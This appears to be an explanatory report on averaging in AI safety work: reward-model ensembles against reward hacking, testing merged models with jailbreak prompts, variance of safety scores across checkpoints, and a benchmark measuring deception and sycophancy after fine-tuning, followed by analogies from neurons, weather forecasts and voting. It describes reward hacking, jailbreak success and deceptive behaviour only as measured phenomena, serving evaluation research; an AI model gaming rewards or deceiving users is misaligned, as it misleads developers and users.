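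In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed averaging the weights of several reward models, a method called WARM, to make such mistakes harder to exploit. *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) lists WARM among several attempts to reduce reward hacking and concludes that much work remained. A literature search found no later experiment that directly tests whether weight-averaged reward models reduce reward hacking.

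There is more evidence on averaging reward models' outputs. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which combining the scores cautiously substantially reduced reward hacking, particularly when the human labels contained errors. Even ensembles of reward models with different pretraining did not eliminate it, because all the members shared some faults.

Suppose a good answer deserves 5 points and a bad one 3. If one of five reward models has a quirk that gives the bad answer 5 extra points, the bad answer's mean score across the ensemble is 4, so the good answer still wins. But if all five models give the bad answer 3 extra points for being long, its mean score is 6 and it wins, no matter how many such models are added. Averaging the models' weights can't be expected to remove a shared fault either, and reward models fine-tuned from the same base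 may have many faults in common.

An ensemble also has the advantage of producing a score from each model, while a weight average produces only one. With the single quirk, the five scores for the bad answer are 8, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so a developer can see the disagreement or use the lowest score instead of the mean. But disagreement isn't always useful. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites an experiment in which choosing new training examples by reward models' uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random.

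### Tests to run on the merged model

Selecting members by accuracy doesn't protect safety, so the developer has to test the finished merge, with the shares, merging method and sampling settings that users will actually get:

1. List what each member learned in fine-tuning, including any harmful or doubtful data. Each domain on the list needs its own questions.
2. Test for broad harm with general questions and standard harmful requests. Include jailbreaks, since ordinary requests may not reveal weak refusals.
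3. Test for narrow harm in every domain from step 1. Use the same kinds of question as in the broad test, so that only the subject changes. If a member may have learned bad medical advice, ask the merged model for medical advice even if it passes every general test.
4. Test refusal and recognition separately. Include harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and ask the model to judge how harmful a request is as well as to answer it. A model that refuses everything would do well on harmful requests alone.
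5. Run the same tests on every member and on the model that the merge will replace. Compare the results prompt by prompt as well as overall.
6. Test safety on tasks of different difficulty. Song and Zheng warn that a merged model's safety may vary with the level of ability a task requires.

The narrow tests need enough answers to detect rare harm. If none of 300 independent answers is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Repeated answers to the same few questions give less assurance, because the model may behave differently on other questions.

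The tests need to be repeated whenever the recipe changes, because raising a harmful adapter's share from 50% to 60% can bring back much of its narrow behaviour while the broad test still looks almost clean. The broad and narrow results need separate limits for the same reason. In the earlier example, with rates of 3% on general questions and 22% on medical ones, a pooled test with nine general questions for every medical one would give a rate of about 5%, and the model would pass a 10% limit.

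## Averaging safety scores across checkpoints

A developer can also train several checkpoints with the same recipe, run the same safety test on each, and average the scores. The mean describes the recipe, but it can hide an unusually unsafe checkpoint and differences in which requests each checkpoint gets wrong.

### What the mean estimates

A recipe is everything the developer fixes before a training run. Everything else that affects the result is random. The mean safety score of k checkpoints trained with the same recipe estimates the expected score for that recipe. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, the mean of k independent runs has a standard error (its typical distance from the expected score) of σ/√k.

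Three runs are a common choice. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), for example, repeats its experiments with three seeds and reports the mean. This is reasonable for studying a training method but a poor way to describe a product. Suppose three checkpoints answer 4%, 6% and 20% of harmful requests. The mean is 10%, but no checkpoint has that rate, and the third has twice that rate.

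The mean doesn't predict the score of the checkpoints' weight average either, as Zhou and Rodolà's merges of misaligned and harmless adapters showed.

### The same mean from different failures

Suppose two checkpoints each fail on 10 of 100 harmful prompts. The mean failure rate is 10% whether or not they fail on the same ten:

| | Same ten prompts | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | 10% | 10% |
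| Prompts that break at least one checkpoint | 10 | 20 |
| Prompts that break both | 10 | 0 |

If the developer publishes both checkpoints, someone with harmful aims can use whichever one answers, so 10 prompts work if the same ones break both checkpoints, and 20 work if there is no overlap. If the developer instead runs both and refuses whenever either refuses, only the prompts that break both work. With independent failures, about 19 prompts would break at least one checkpoint and about one would break both.

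A single checkpoint's score can hide a similar difference, because most language models generate text partly at random. On a test of 100 prompts, a failure rate of 10% could mean that ten prompts always get a harmful answer, or that every prompt gets one a tenth of the time. In the second case, someone who sends the same prompt 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Testers need to collect several answers to each prompt to tell these cases apart.

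### Failure profiles of 150 models

Whether real checkpoints fail on the same prompts depends on what they have in common. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the pretraining data, the pretraining run and the later training. They started with 75 base models from DataDecide, a public collection, each with a billion parameters. The models were pretrained on 25 data recipes (different sources, filters and mixtures of text), with three runs for each recipe. The researchers then trained every base model on the same examples to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They did this post-training twice per base model, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

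Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent answers that were not refusals. The list of these rates is the model's failure profile.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two identical models wouldn't correlate perfectly. To correct for this noise, the researchers divided the correlation between two profiles by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the models' reliabilities, estimated from how well half of a model's answers agree with the other half. For example, a raw correlation of 0.93 between two models that each have a reliability of 0.945 becomes 0.984.

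| What two models share | Mean corrected correlation | Chance that a prompt that almost always breaks one model does the same to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

"Almost always" means at least nine times in ten. A new pretraining run on the same data changed the profile far more than reordering the post-training examples did, and changing the pretraining data as well made little further difference. The correlations came in this order for all 25 recipes. Before the experiment, Chang and colleagues predicted that changing the data would matter at least as much as a new run.

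Repeating a training run with the same seed doesn't reproduce the same profile. The researchers repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and the resulting models correlated at 0.844 with each other and with those from the original run. Models trained on the same data with different seeds correlated at 0.814. In a separate test, runs that shared a seed had slightly different weights after the first training step, probably because GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order. Kwok and colleagues found that such small early differences are enough to lead training to a different solution.

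The profiles still have a lot in common. The researchers took the 10% of prompts that most often made one model fail. These prompts made a model from another run on the same data fail 93% as often as the first. The researchers chose the prompts using half of the first model's answers and measured its failure rate on the other half, so that chance would not distort the comparison.

However, few prompts broke every model. About 16% of the prompts almost always broke both models built on one base model, 6.8% almost always broke all six models from one data recipe, and 0.4% almost always broke all 150. Part of this decline occurs because a prompt has to break more models to be counted.

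A system that refuses whenever either of two models refuses should gain more when the two models come from different pretraining runs. Such a pair reduced the share of prompts that almost always succeed 1.28 times as much as a pair built on the same base model. Chang and colleagues had predicted 1.5 times.

The results also show limits to what a developer can learn from attacking a single checkpoint. The type of jailbreak that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of model pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

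### How many models to test

The data recipe affects how often a model fails more than which prompts it fails on. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in the models' mean failure rates to the data recipe, 32% to the base model within a recipe and 19% to the post-training seed. These shares are rough, and the 95% interval for the data recipe runs from 12% to 70%.

Comparing two recipes by testing one model from each is therefore risky. In 23.4% of such comparisons, the two models ranked in the opposite order from their recipes' six-model means. Even when those means were at least two percentage points apart, the order was reversed 14.8% of the time.

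Testing more models helps, but it matters which ones. Let σ_b be the standard deviation between base models of one recipe, and σ_p the standard deviation between post-training seeds on one base model. With b base models and p post-training seeds on each, the variance of the recipe's estimated mean is

σ_b²/b + σ_p²/(bp).

In this study σ_b was about 2.7 percentage points and σ_p about 2.1. The standard errors, in percentage points, were:

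| Base models | One seed each | Two seeds each | Four seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 2.20 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 1.69 |

Three models from three pretraining runs give a more accurate estimate than four models from one run (an error of 1.99 points compared with 2.93). Adding post-training seeds to a single base model can't reduce the error below about 2.7 points. Reducing it to one point would take 12 base models, according to the same formula. The recipes' means had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so the error from testing one model per recipe is about as large as the differences between recipes.

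Refusals of harmless prompts were even less predictable, with a standard error of 4.51 points for a single model. Reducing that to two points would take about six base models.

Extra pretraining runs use a lot of compute. In this study, one took about 745 GPU-hours, 25 times as many as post-training a model. A developer who will build every product on the same base model and only wants to compare fine-tuning methods on it doesn't need them, because variation between base models doesn't matter for that comparison. Extra fine-tuning seeds are a better use of compute in that case.

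### The judge's errors and the range of models

The judge counted many refusals as failures. Two of the researchers labelled 400 answers from the 150 models by hand, without seeing the judge's labels. They estimated that about 30% of the answers were failures, compared with the judge's 55%. The judge caught 98% of the real failures, but only 53% of the answers it counted as failures actually were. Correcting for these errors lowers the mean failure rate over all the models from 52.8% to 27.8%.

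An error that raises every model's score by the same factor changes the mean but not the order of the models or the correlations between them. The correction therefore only reduced the difference between sharing a pretraining run and sharing only the data from 0.173 to 0.168. A more serious possibility is that two models with the same base give nearly identical answers, so the judge makes the same mistakes on both and overstates their similarity. To check this, the researchers labelled another 1,200 answers from four models. Their labels still gave a difference of 0.156, compared with 0.203 from the judge, but the 95% interval was wide (0.036 to 0.294).

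The variance shares are more sensitive to the judge. When Chang and colleagues used another judge, the standard deviations were 1.7 points for data recipes, 2.4 for base models and 1.8 for post-training seeds. These imply that the data recipe explains only about 24% of the variance and the base model about 48%. The results support testing several base models with either judge, but those from the second judge don't support the claim that data has the largest influence on the mean score.

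All 150 models were post-trained on the same safety data. When the researchers replaced that data for three of the base models, models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data correlated at 0.558, compared with 0.811 for models from different runs with the same safety data. The finding that the run matters more than the data therefore applies to pretraining data, not safety data. Most of the drop came from prompts in WildJailbreak, a collection whose training examples were part of the original safety data.

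The largest models in the study have a billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial systems have. The difference between sharing a run and sharing only the data was 0.204 with 150 million parameters, 0.211 with 300 million and 0.171 with a billion. Results from three small sizes don't show what would happen in a much larger model. Repeating the experiment at seven billion parameters would take a lot of compute, since one earlier study needed about 15,000 GPU-hours for each pretraining run of that size.

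### Fine-tuning seeds and sampling noise

Most developers start from someone else's base model and can vary only the fine-tuning. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on ordinary instruction data without safety-related questions. They used five seeds for each setting and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, 150 in total. They then measured what share of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled.

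In the most extreme case, the same recipe gave a score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests. At a temperature of 0.7, part of such a gap can come from random sampling during the test. At zero, a model always picks the most probable word, so only the training seed can cause differences. When Fraser and colleagues repeated the test five times on the same model at 0.7, the scores varied, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

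Fine-tuning on the human-written data made the models more harmful in every case, an effect large enough to be clear despite this noise. Smaller effects were harder to establish. For example, the Llama models were more harmful on average at the higher temperature, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one seed might have concluded the opposite.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) isolates sampling noise by testing four fixed models on 876 harmful prompts, at four temperatures with five sampling seeds each. Each result was classed as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18–28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the result varied across the 20 combinations of temperature and seed. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer gave the same result as repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, but 90.3% of the time at temperature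 1. The paper recommends one answer per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

Training seeds can also affect one safety score more than another. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for three ways of fine-tuning Qwen3-8B. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts differed by at most 2.3 percentage points between seeds, but the rate of needless refusals on XSTest differed by up to 8 points. Chang and colleagues also found larger variation on harmless prompts.

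Two seeds can reveal a large difference in scores, but they are too few to estimate reliably how much scores usually vary between seeds. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for their true standard deviation runs from about 0.4 to 32 times the two-seed estimate. With five seeds, the interval is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

### When the main source of variance changes

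Experiments on image generators show why the spread measured for one recipe may not apply to later ones. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained a text-to-image model on nearly eight million images, 1.2% of them unsafe, and again without the unsafe images, using five training seeds for each version. Every trained model produced 10,000 images with each of five generation seeds, mostly in response to prompts meant to elicit unsafe images.

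| | Unfiltered data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean share of unsafe images | 21.8% | 17.7% |
| Standard deviation of the 25 results | 0.65 points | 2.68 points |
| Range of the training seeds' means | 21.6–22.0% | 14.5–19.3% |
| Variance from the training seed | 6% | 55% |
| Variance from the generation seed | 50% | 23% |

Filtering made the model safer on average but made the results of individual training runs less predictable. A developer who had measured the spread only on unfiltered data would have thought one run was enough.

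The published figures probably contain a copying error. For both versions of the data, the five results for one training seed are identical to the five results for one generation seed, in the same order. Leaving out that training seed doesn't change the conclusion. By the same calculation, the training seed then accounts for about 9% of the variance with unfiltered data and 79% with filtered data.

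Friedrich and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.7–18.8% for the filtered data. This interval is too narrow because it treats all 25 results as independent, although they come from only five trained models. Calculating it from the five models' means gives about 15.2–20.2%. This is still below the interval for the unfiltered data, 21.5–22.1%, so the evidence that filtering helped remains good.

### One rate can hide different behaviours

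Each checkpoint's score is already an average over many prompts, so two checkpoints can have the same score but misbehave in different ways. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called EMERGE to measure these differences. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, which gave 104 fine-tuned models. They measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, dangerous content and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

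If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it, EMERGE reports the shift

Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r).

Δ is the share of the possible increase that happened. For example, a rise from 60% to 72% is 12 points out of a possible 40, so Δ is 0.3.

The researchers compared these shifts with the overall rate from the usual test of eight general questions. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical overall rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The median of the largest difference in each pair was 0.28, compared with 0.07 when they tested one model on different random samples of the prompts. Models fine-tuned on insecure code had a mean rate of 0.00 on the eight questions but a mean shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Models fine-tuned on one set of misaligned mathematics data also had a mean rate of 0.00, but their mean shift in deception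 was 0.31.

The overall rate is still useful for measuring how much a model has changed. It correlated at 0.84 with the mean shift over the eight behaviours. Pairs with identical rates differed in that mean by a median of 0.041, compared with 0.243 for pairs with different rates.

Some of the differences between behaviours are smaller than they look. Deception accounted for 63% of the cases where two models had the same overall rate but differed by more than 0.20 on some behaviour. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, at rates of 46–70%, and for a model that starts at 70%, a shift of 0.20 is a rise of only six percentage points. Domingues and colleagues also used a single seed for each combination of model and dataset, so some of the differences may come from the seed rather than the data.

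### Reporting scores for several checkpoints

The following procedure keeps the information that a single mean would lose:

1. State what varies between the checkpoints. To assess a whole recipe, repeat the pretraining if possible. To assess a fine-tuning method on one base model, repeat only the fine-tuning.
2. Test every checkpoint with the same prompts, judge and sampling settings. Report each checkpoint's score, with separate rates for different kinds of harm and for needless refusals.
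3. Give the mean, the standard deviation, the worst score and the number of checkpoints. The worst score depends on how many checkpoints one tests. With a standard deviation of 3.44 points, the worst of three would on average be about 2.9 points above the mean failure rate, and the worst of ten about 5.3 points above it.
4. Run the whole test at least twice on each checkpoint, to separate training variance from sampling variance.
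5. Save the results for every prompt. Report how many prompts break at least one checkpoint and how many break all of them.
6. Check a sample of the judge's labels by hand, and state the threshold for counting an answer as harmful. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, changing the threshold changed the misalignment rates but not the overall pattern before and after fine-tuning.
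7. Test the model that users will actually get, even if it's one of the checkpoints. Include the prompts that broke any of the others.

Step 4 might produce these failure rates:

| Checkpoint | First test | Second test | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| B | 12% | 14% | 13% |
| C | 19% | 21% | 20% |

The two tests of each checkpoint differ by 2 points, which gives a sampling variance of 2. The three checkpoint means have a variance of 31. Each mean averages two tests, so sampling noise contributes 2/2 = 1 of this. Training accounts for the other 30, which is a standard deviation of about 5.5 points.

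The overall mean is 14%, with a standard error of √(31/3), or 3.2 points. Treating the six results as independent would give 2.1 points, which is too low because they come from only three checkpoints. Running the test many more times on the same checkpoints would barely reduce the error, from 3.21 to 3.16 points. Training three more checkpoints would reduce it to about 2.3.

A developer who releases the checkpoint with the best score should test it again with new prompts, because part of its lead may be due to chance.

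## How averaging works out in neurons, forecasts and groups

The mean safety score of several checkpoints can differ from the score of every one of them. The same can happen with averaged weather forecasts, majority votes, group learning curves and model neurons built from average measurements, though not always for the same reason.

### A neuron built from average measurements

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. The current that produces a spike flows through ion channels, which are pores in the cell's membrane that let through charged atoms such as sodium and potassium. The maximal conductance of one kind of channel measures how easily current flows when all the channels of that kind are open. To build a computer model of a neuron, neuroscientists often measure these conductances in many animals and use the means.

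In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) tested the practice of building a model neuron from average conductances. In 22 samples of one identified crab neuron, each of three potassium conductances varied about three- to fourfold. The researchers built 2,000 model neurons, choosing five maximal conductances at random for each. Of these, 164 fired bursts of exactly one spike. The researchers treated these 164 as measurements of the same neuron in different animals and averaged their conductances. A new model built from those averages fired three spikes per burst.

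When a model built from means behaves incorrectly, neuroscientists usually adjust its values within the measured spread. That would often have failed here too. Of another 500 models that Golowasch and colleagues built with conductances within one standard deviation of the mean, only 28% fired one spike per burst.

Two of the five conductances largely determine the result. A second spike needs enough sodium current to start it, and enough of one potassium current to reset the cell after the spike before it. A neuron therefore fires only one spike if either conductance is low. On a plot of sodium against potassium, the one-spike neurons form an L, with one arm along each axis. Three of them, which have the same values for the other three conductances, show the shape:

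| Model neuron | Sodium conductance (mS/cm²) | Potassium conductance (mS/cm²) | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| C | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Mean of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

A and C are on different arms of the L, and B is near the corner. The midpoint of A and C is (225, 60), which is outside the L. Golowasch and colleagues found more than one spike per burst in a model with almost these values (229 and 60.2), although its other conductances were different. The midpoint of A and B is (225, 20), which is on A's arm, so a model neuron with those values should still fire one spike.

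A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and a convex set always contains the mean of its members. The L isn't convex, so its mean can fall outside it, as it does here. But for every spike count above one, the mean of all the models that fired that many spikes also fired that many.

The failure doesn't show up in the usual statistics. Neither the sodium nor the potassium values of the 164 neurons fall into two separate groups, and means, variances and covariances don't describe the edges of a region. Golowasch and colleagues recommend measuring several conductances in the same cell and plotting them against each other. If that isn't possible, computer models can help find out which relationships matter. The researchers also suspect that some of the fine-tuning modellers do by hand corrects for failures of averaging rather than measurement errors.

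### Correlated conductances

The random models cover every combination the researchers allowed, but a crab may never produce most of them. Experiments on real cells have found that some conductances, or the levels of the gene products behind them, rise and fall together. Whether this makes averaging safer depends on the shape of the relationship. If every cell has twice as much of one conductance as another, their mean does too. If the product of the two has to be 4, cells at (1, 4) and (4, 1) both work, but their mean, (2.5, 2.5), fails because its product is 6.25.

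Taylor, Goaillard and Marder (2009), in *How Multiple Conductances Determine Electrophysiological Properties in a Multicompartment Model*, looked for such relationships in a more detailed model of another crab neuron. They tried 594,910 random combinations of 17 parameters and kept the 1,304 that behaved like the real cell, judged by limits on nine electrical properties. Most pairs of parameters were barely correlated. Of the 136 correlations, 126 were between −0.2 and 0.2, and the strongest was 0.49. In this model, at least, a neuron doesn't need strong correlations to behave correctly. The correlations in real cells may instead come from how genes are regulated, for instance if one protein controls several kinds of channel.

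Taylor and colleagues also ran a test much like the one for loss barriers. They drew straight lines between pairs of working models and checked four equally spaced points on each line. For many pairs, at least one point failed. But they could connect all 1,304 models by going through other working models, just as B connects A and C around the corner of the L. The working models therefore seem to form one connected region that isn't convex. Separately trained image classifiers show much the same pattern, with curved paths of low loss connecting them.

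Hudson and Prinz (2010), in *Conductance Ratios and Cellular Identity*, used a database of about 1.7 million model neurons. They sorted the models by their activity and looked for pairs of conductances with a roughly linear relationship. About a third of the correlations they found were negative, although experiments had found only positive ones. When they selected models by a correlation alone, those models were more likely to show one particular feature of activity, but the benefit was less clear when a cell had to show several features at once. An averaged neuron may therefore not behave like the neurons it was averaged from, even if it preserves a correlation between their conductances.

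In *Dimensionality reduction of neuronal degeneracy reveals two interfering physiological mechanisms*, Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2024) studied models of a bursting neuron and a slowly firing dopamine neuron. In both, the largest pattern of variation accounted for about 40% of the variance and was close to a proportional change in all the conductances. This kind of variation is easy to average. Scaling up every conductance by the same factor keeps their ratios, and so the firing pattern, but makes the cell respond less to input. Much of the remaining variation came from different ratios that produce similar activity, which may not be easy to average.

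Averaging is safe when cells' conductances differ only by proportional scaling, because the mean keeps the same ratio. For example, conductances of (1, 2) and (3, 6) average to (2, 4). By contrast, averaging doesn't preserve the product of weights that stays constant in the rescaled |x| network. Averaging the different ratios that Fyon and colleagues describe could be safe or unsafe, depending on whether the combinations of conductances that work lie on a straight line or a curve.

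*Multiple models to capture the variability in biological neurons and networks* (2011) recommends building a population of models instead of a single generic one. This avoids the problem because every model can be a working neuron, but it requires running many models, as an output ensemble does.

### The argument about whole brains

A commenter on an online forum argues that the failure of averaging found by Golowasch and colleagues is a fundamental difficulty for whole brain emulation (simulating an entire brain in detail), and that the difficulty gets exponentially worse as the simulated system grows.

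This is an argument rather than a finding, because the study modelled single neurons and didn't test how errors add up in a network. If each of a hundred averaged cells had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be less than one in 30,000. But a network might still work with some faulty cells, or fail even though every cell works on its own.

The argument also applies only to simulations that combine measurements from different animals. Researchers could simulate one particular brain without averaging if they could measure all the relevant values in it. Asterisk's *We can must and will simulate nematode brains* (2025) attributes the slow progress of OpenWorm, a project to simulate a small worm, to a lack of data. The two explanations are compatible, because researchers who can't measure enough in one animal have a reason to average over several.

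### The mean of a weather ensemble

Weather forecasters average outputs instead of parameters. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a control forecast and 50 others with small changes, and considers all of them equally valid. The forecasts are nearly identical at first, so their mean is close to the control forecast. According to ECMWF, once the small differences grow, the mean is on average more reliable than the control and changes less from one day's forecast to the next.

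The mean of an ensemble forecast can also show weather that no member predicts. ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products*, a guide for forecasters, describes a case in which every member has a deep low-pressure system with gale-force winds, but each puts it in a different place. The mean shows only a broad, shallow low, which suggests weak winds.

For example, suppose five towns have a normal pressure of 1,010 hPa, and each of five ensemble members predicts a storm with a pressure of 970 hPa in a different town. The mean is 1,002 hPa in every town. Wind comes from differences in pressure, so the mean forecast has no wind even though every member predicts a storm.

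The mean is still a more accurate forecast than any single member by a common measure, mean squared error. Suppose the real storm is equally likely to hit any of the five towns. The mean forecast is then wrong by 32 hPa in the town with the storm and by 8 hPa in each of the others, so its mean squared error is 256. A single member is exactly right one time in five. The rest of the time it is wrong by 40 hPa in two towns, which gives a mean squared error of 640. Its expected error is therefore 512, twice that of the mean. But someone deciding whether to close a harbour needs to know that all five members predict a storm, and the mean does not show that.

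ECMWF notes that meteorologists have been wary of ensemble means, partly because they aren't physically consistent states of the atmosphere. When the ensemble members differ a lot, it advises forecasters to use probabilities instead of the mean, especially for rain and cloud. In the example, the mean pressure doesn't show that each town has a 20% chance of a storm.

Smoothing can also appear in a single forecast, because a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the mean of the possible outcomes. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* reports smoothing in AIFS Single, a machine-learning model that makes one forecast, but not in the individual members of the ensemble version. ECMWF attributes the sharper members to their loss function, which doesn't encourage smoothing. However, ECMWF warns that these members are probably less physically consistent than forecasts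 from its conventional model.

### Majority votes on linked questions

A group can contradict itself by majority vote even if none of its members does. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a contract banned an act (p), whether the defendant did it (q), and whether the defendant therefore broke the contract (p and q):

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
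| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority holds that the contract banned the act, that the defendant did it, and that the defendant didn't break the contract.

In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can always give complete and consistent answers to questions linked like these if it accepts any consistent set of views from each voter, treats all voters alike, and decides every proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition. A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of these conditions. For example, the defendant loses if the group votes only on p and q and works out the conclusion from those results, but wins if the group votes only on the conclusion.

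The inconsistency comes from rounding each share of the votes to yes or no. The shares of judges who answer yes are 2/3 for p, 2/3 for q and 1/3 for "p and q". These are coherent as probabilities, since there could be a one-third chance that both p and q are true, a one-third chance that only p is, and a one-third chance that only q is. Rounding each share separately gives yes, yes and no, which can't all be right.

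How often this happens depends on how much the judges disagree. Each judge can hold one of four consistent positions on p and q. If all four were equally likely and the judges decided independently, the contradiction would occur in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. It can't occur if two of the three judges hold the same position, because those two form the majority on every question.

The same problem can affect a vote among checkpoints. When checkpoints vote on several linked questions, the winning answers may form a set that no single checkpoint gave. A developer who combines checkpoints by voting should therefore check related answers against each other.

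### Learning curves that no learner follows

Suppose ten people practise a task, and each goes from always failing to always succeeding in a single jump. One person makes the jump after the first trial, another after the second, and so on. The group's success rate rises by ten percentage points per trial and reaches 50% after the fifth, although no individual's rate is ever 50%. Ten people who each improved by ten points per trial would produce the same group curve.

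Estes (1956), in *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data*, warned psychologists against inferring the shape of individual learning from a group curve. He still saw a use for group curves, since a researcher with a theory of how individuals learn can calculate the group curve it implies and compare that with the data. Averaging also preserves some shapes, such as straight lines, but the mean of exponential curves with different rates isn't exponential. If two people start with the same number of errors, and one's errors fall by half on every trial while the other's fall by three quarters, their mean error falls by 62.5% on the first trial but only by 58% on the second.

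For the ten learners who jump, averaging a parameter works better than averaging the outputs. They jump after 5.5 trials on average, and a learner who jumped at about that time would behave like the others. In the neuron study, however, the researchers couldn't safely average the parameters, so neither kind of average is safer in general.

Neuroscientists have argued over a similar question. When monkeys watch moving dots, the average activity of some neurons rises gradually. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that on single trials, activity seems to jump in some neurons and rise gradually in others, and that many neurons don't resemble the average. Each neuron fires only a few spikes per trial, so researchers can't easily tell a jump from a gradual rise.

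Tlaie (2024) proposes two conditions for an average response to be meaningful. Single responses should be consistent enough that the average is recognisable in them, and responses closer to the average should lead to correct behaviour more often. The first condition tests whether the average is representative, as does comparing a soup's answers with its members', while the second tests whether being close to the average is useful.

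### Why model soups usually avoid the problem

The examples differ in what people average and in what the members have in common:

| Case | What is averaged | Do the members share an origin? | Do the acceptable states contain the mean? | Is the result tested before use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-spike model neurons | Parameters | No, random values | No | Usually, and then adjusted |
| Weather ensemble | Outputs | Yes, nearly the same starting weather | At first, but often not later | Meteorologists compare past forecasts with the weather |
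| Majority vote | Yes-or-no answers | Not necessarily | Not always | Only if someone checks consistency |
| Group learning curve | Outputs | The same task, but different learners | Not if learners jump | Only by looking at individuals |
| Greedy model soup | Parameters | Yes, one base model | Usually | Yes, after every addition |
| Independently trained networks | Parameters | No | Usually not at ordinary widths | Only if someone measures the barrier |

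A model soup is an average of parameters, like the neuron Golowasch and colleagues built, so it could fail in the same way. Neural networks are not generally protected from this failure. In experiments by Frankle and colleagues, copies of the larger networks averaged well only if they had shared enough training.

Models fine-tuned from the same base are therefore like A and B, which lie on the same arm of the L. Near a shared base model, the set of good networks often behaves as if it were convex, although the whole set isn't. Independently trained networks are more like A and C. Each works, but the straight line between them usually passes outside the set of good networks.

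One could also make a soup of neurons by selecting which ones to average. Suppose a researcher starts with A, tries adding C and then tries adding B, keeping each addition only if the average still fires one spike per burst. The average of A and C should fail, so the researcher would leave out C. The average of A and B should pass. The resulting neuron would work, but it would represent only one arm of the L. Similarly, a greedy soup may be consistent because it leaves out the models that would have made it representative of the whole set.

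Selection and a shared origin can't substitute for each other. With independently trained networks of ordinary width, the greedy method would probably reject every addition and return the best single network. The tool-calling models shared an origin, but their uniform soup, made without selection, was weak.

The comparison with neurons has limits. Averaging separately trained networks fails partly because their hidden units are in different orders, so matching the units can sometimes repair the average. A sodium conductance means the same thing in every cell, so no relabelling would bring the mean neuron back into the L. Some very wide networks also average well without any shared training, and the neuron study has no counterpart to this. Real neurons of one type share a developmental programme, so they have more in common than the 164 random models did and may be easier to average, but experiments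 with random models can't show whether they are.

Weather forecasts, like copies of a network, can start almost identical and then drift apart. Forecasters average outputs, so the closest counterpart is an output ensemble rather than a soup. Averaging outputs suits classifiers better than weather forecasts, because the mean of several sets of probabilities is always a valid set of probabilities, but the mean of several possible weather maps may show weather that could not occur.

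Majority voting has a hard cut-off that weight averaging doesn't. A language model can still contradict itself in the same way if it picks the most probable answer to each question separately, because that is also a form of rounding. Testing its accuracy one question at a time wouldn't reveal the contradiction.

Group learning curves are the least like model soups, because they summarize learners' results and aren't used as learners themselves. They are more like the mean safety score of several checkpoints, which can be correct and still lead someone to the wrong conclusion about an individual checkpoint.
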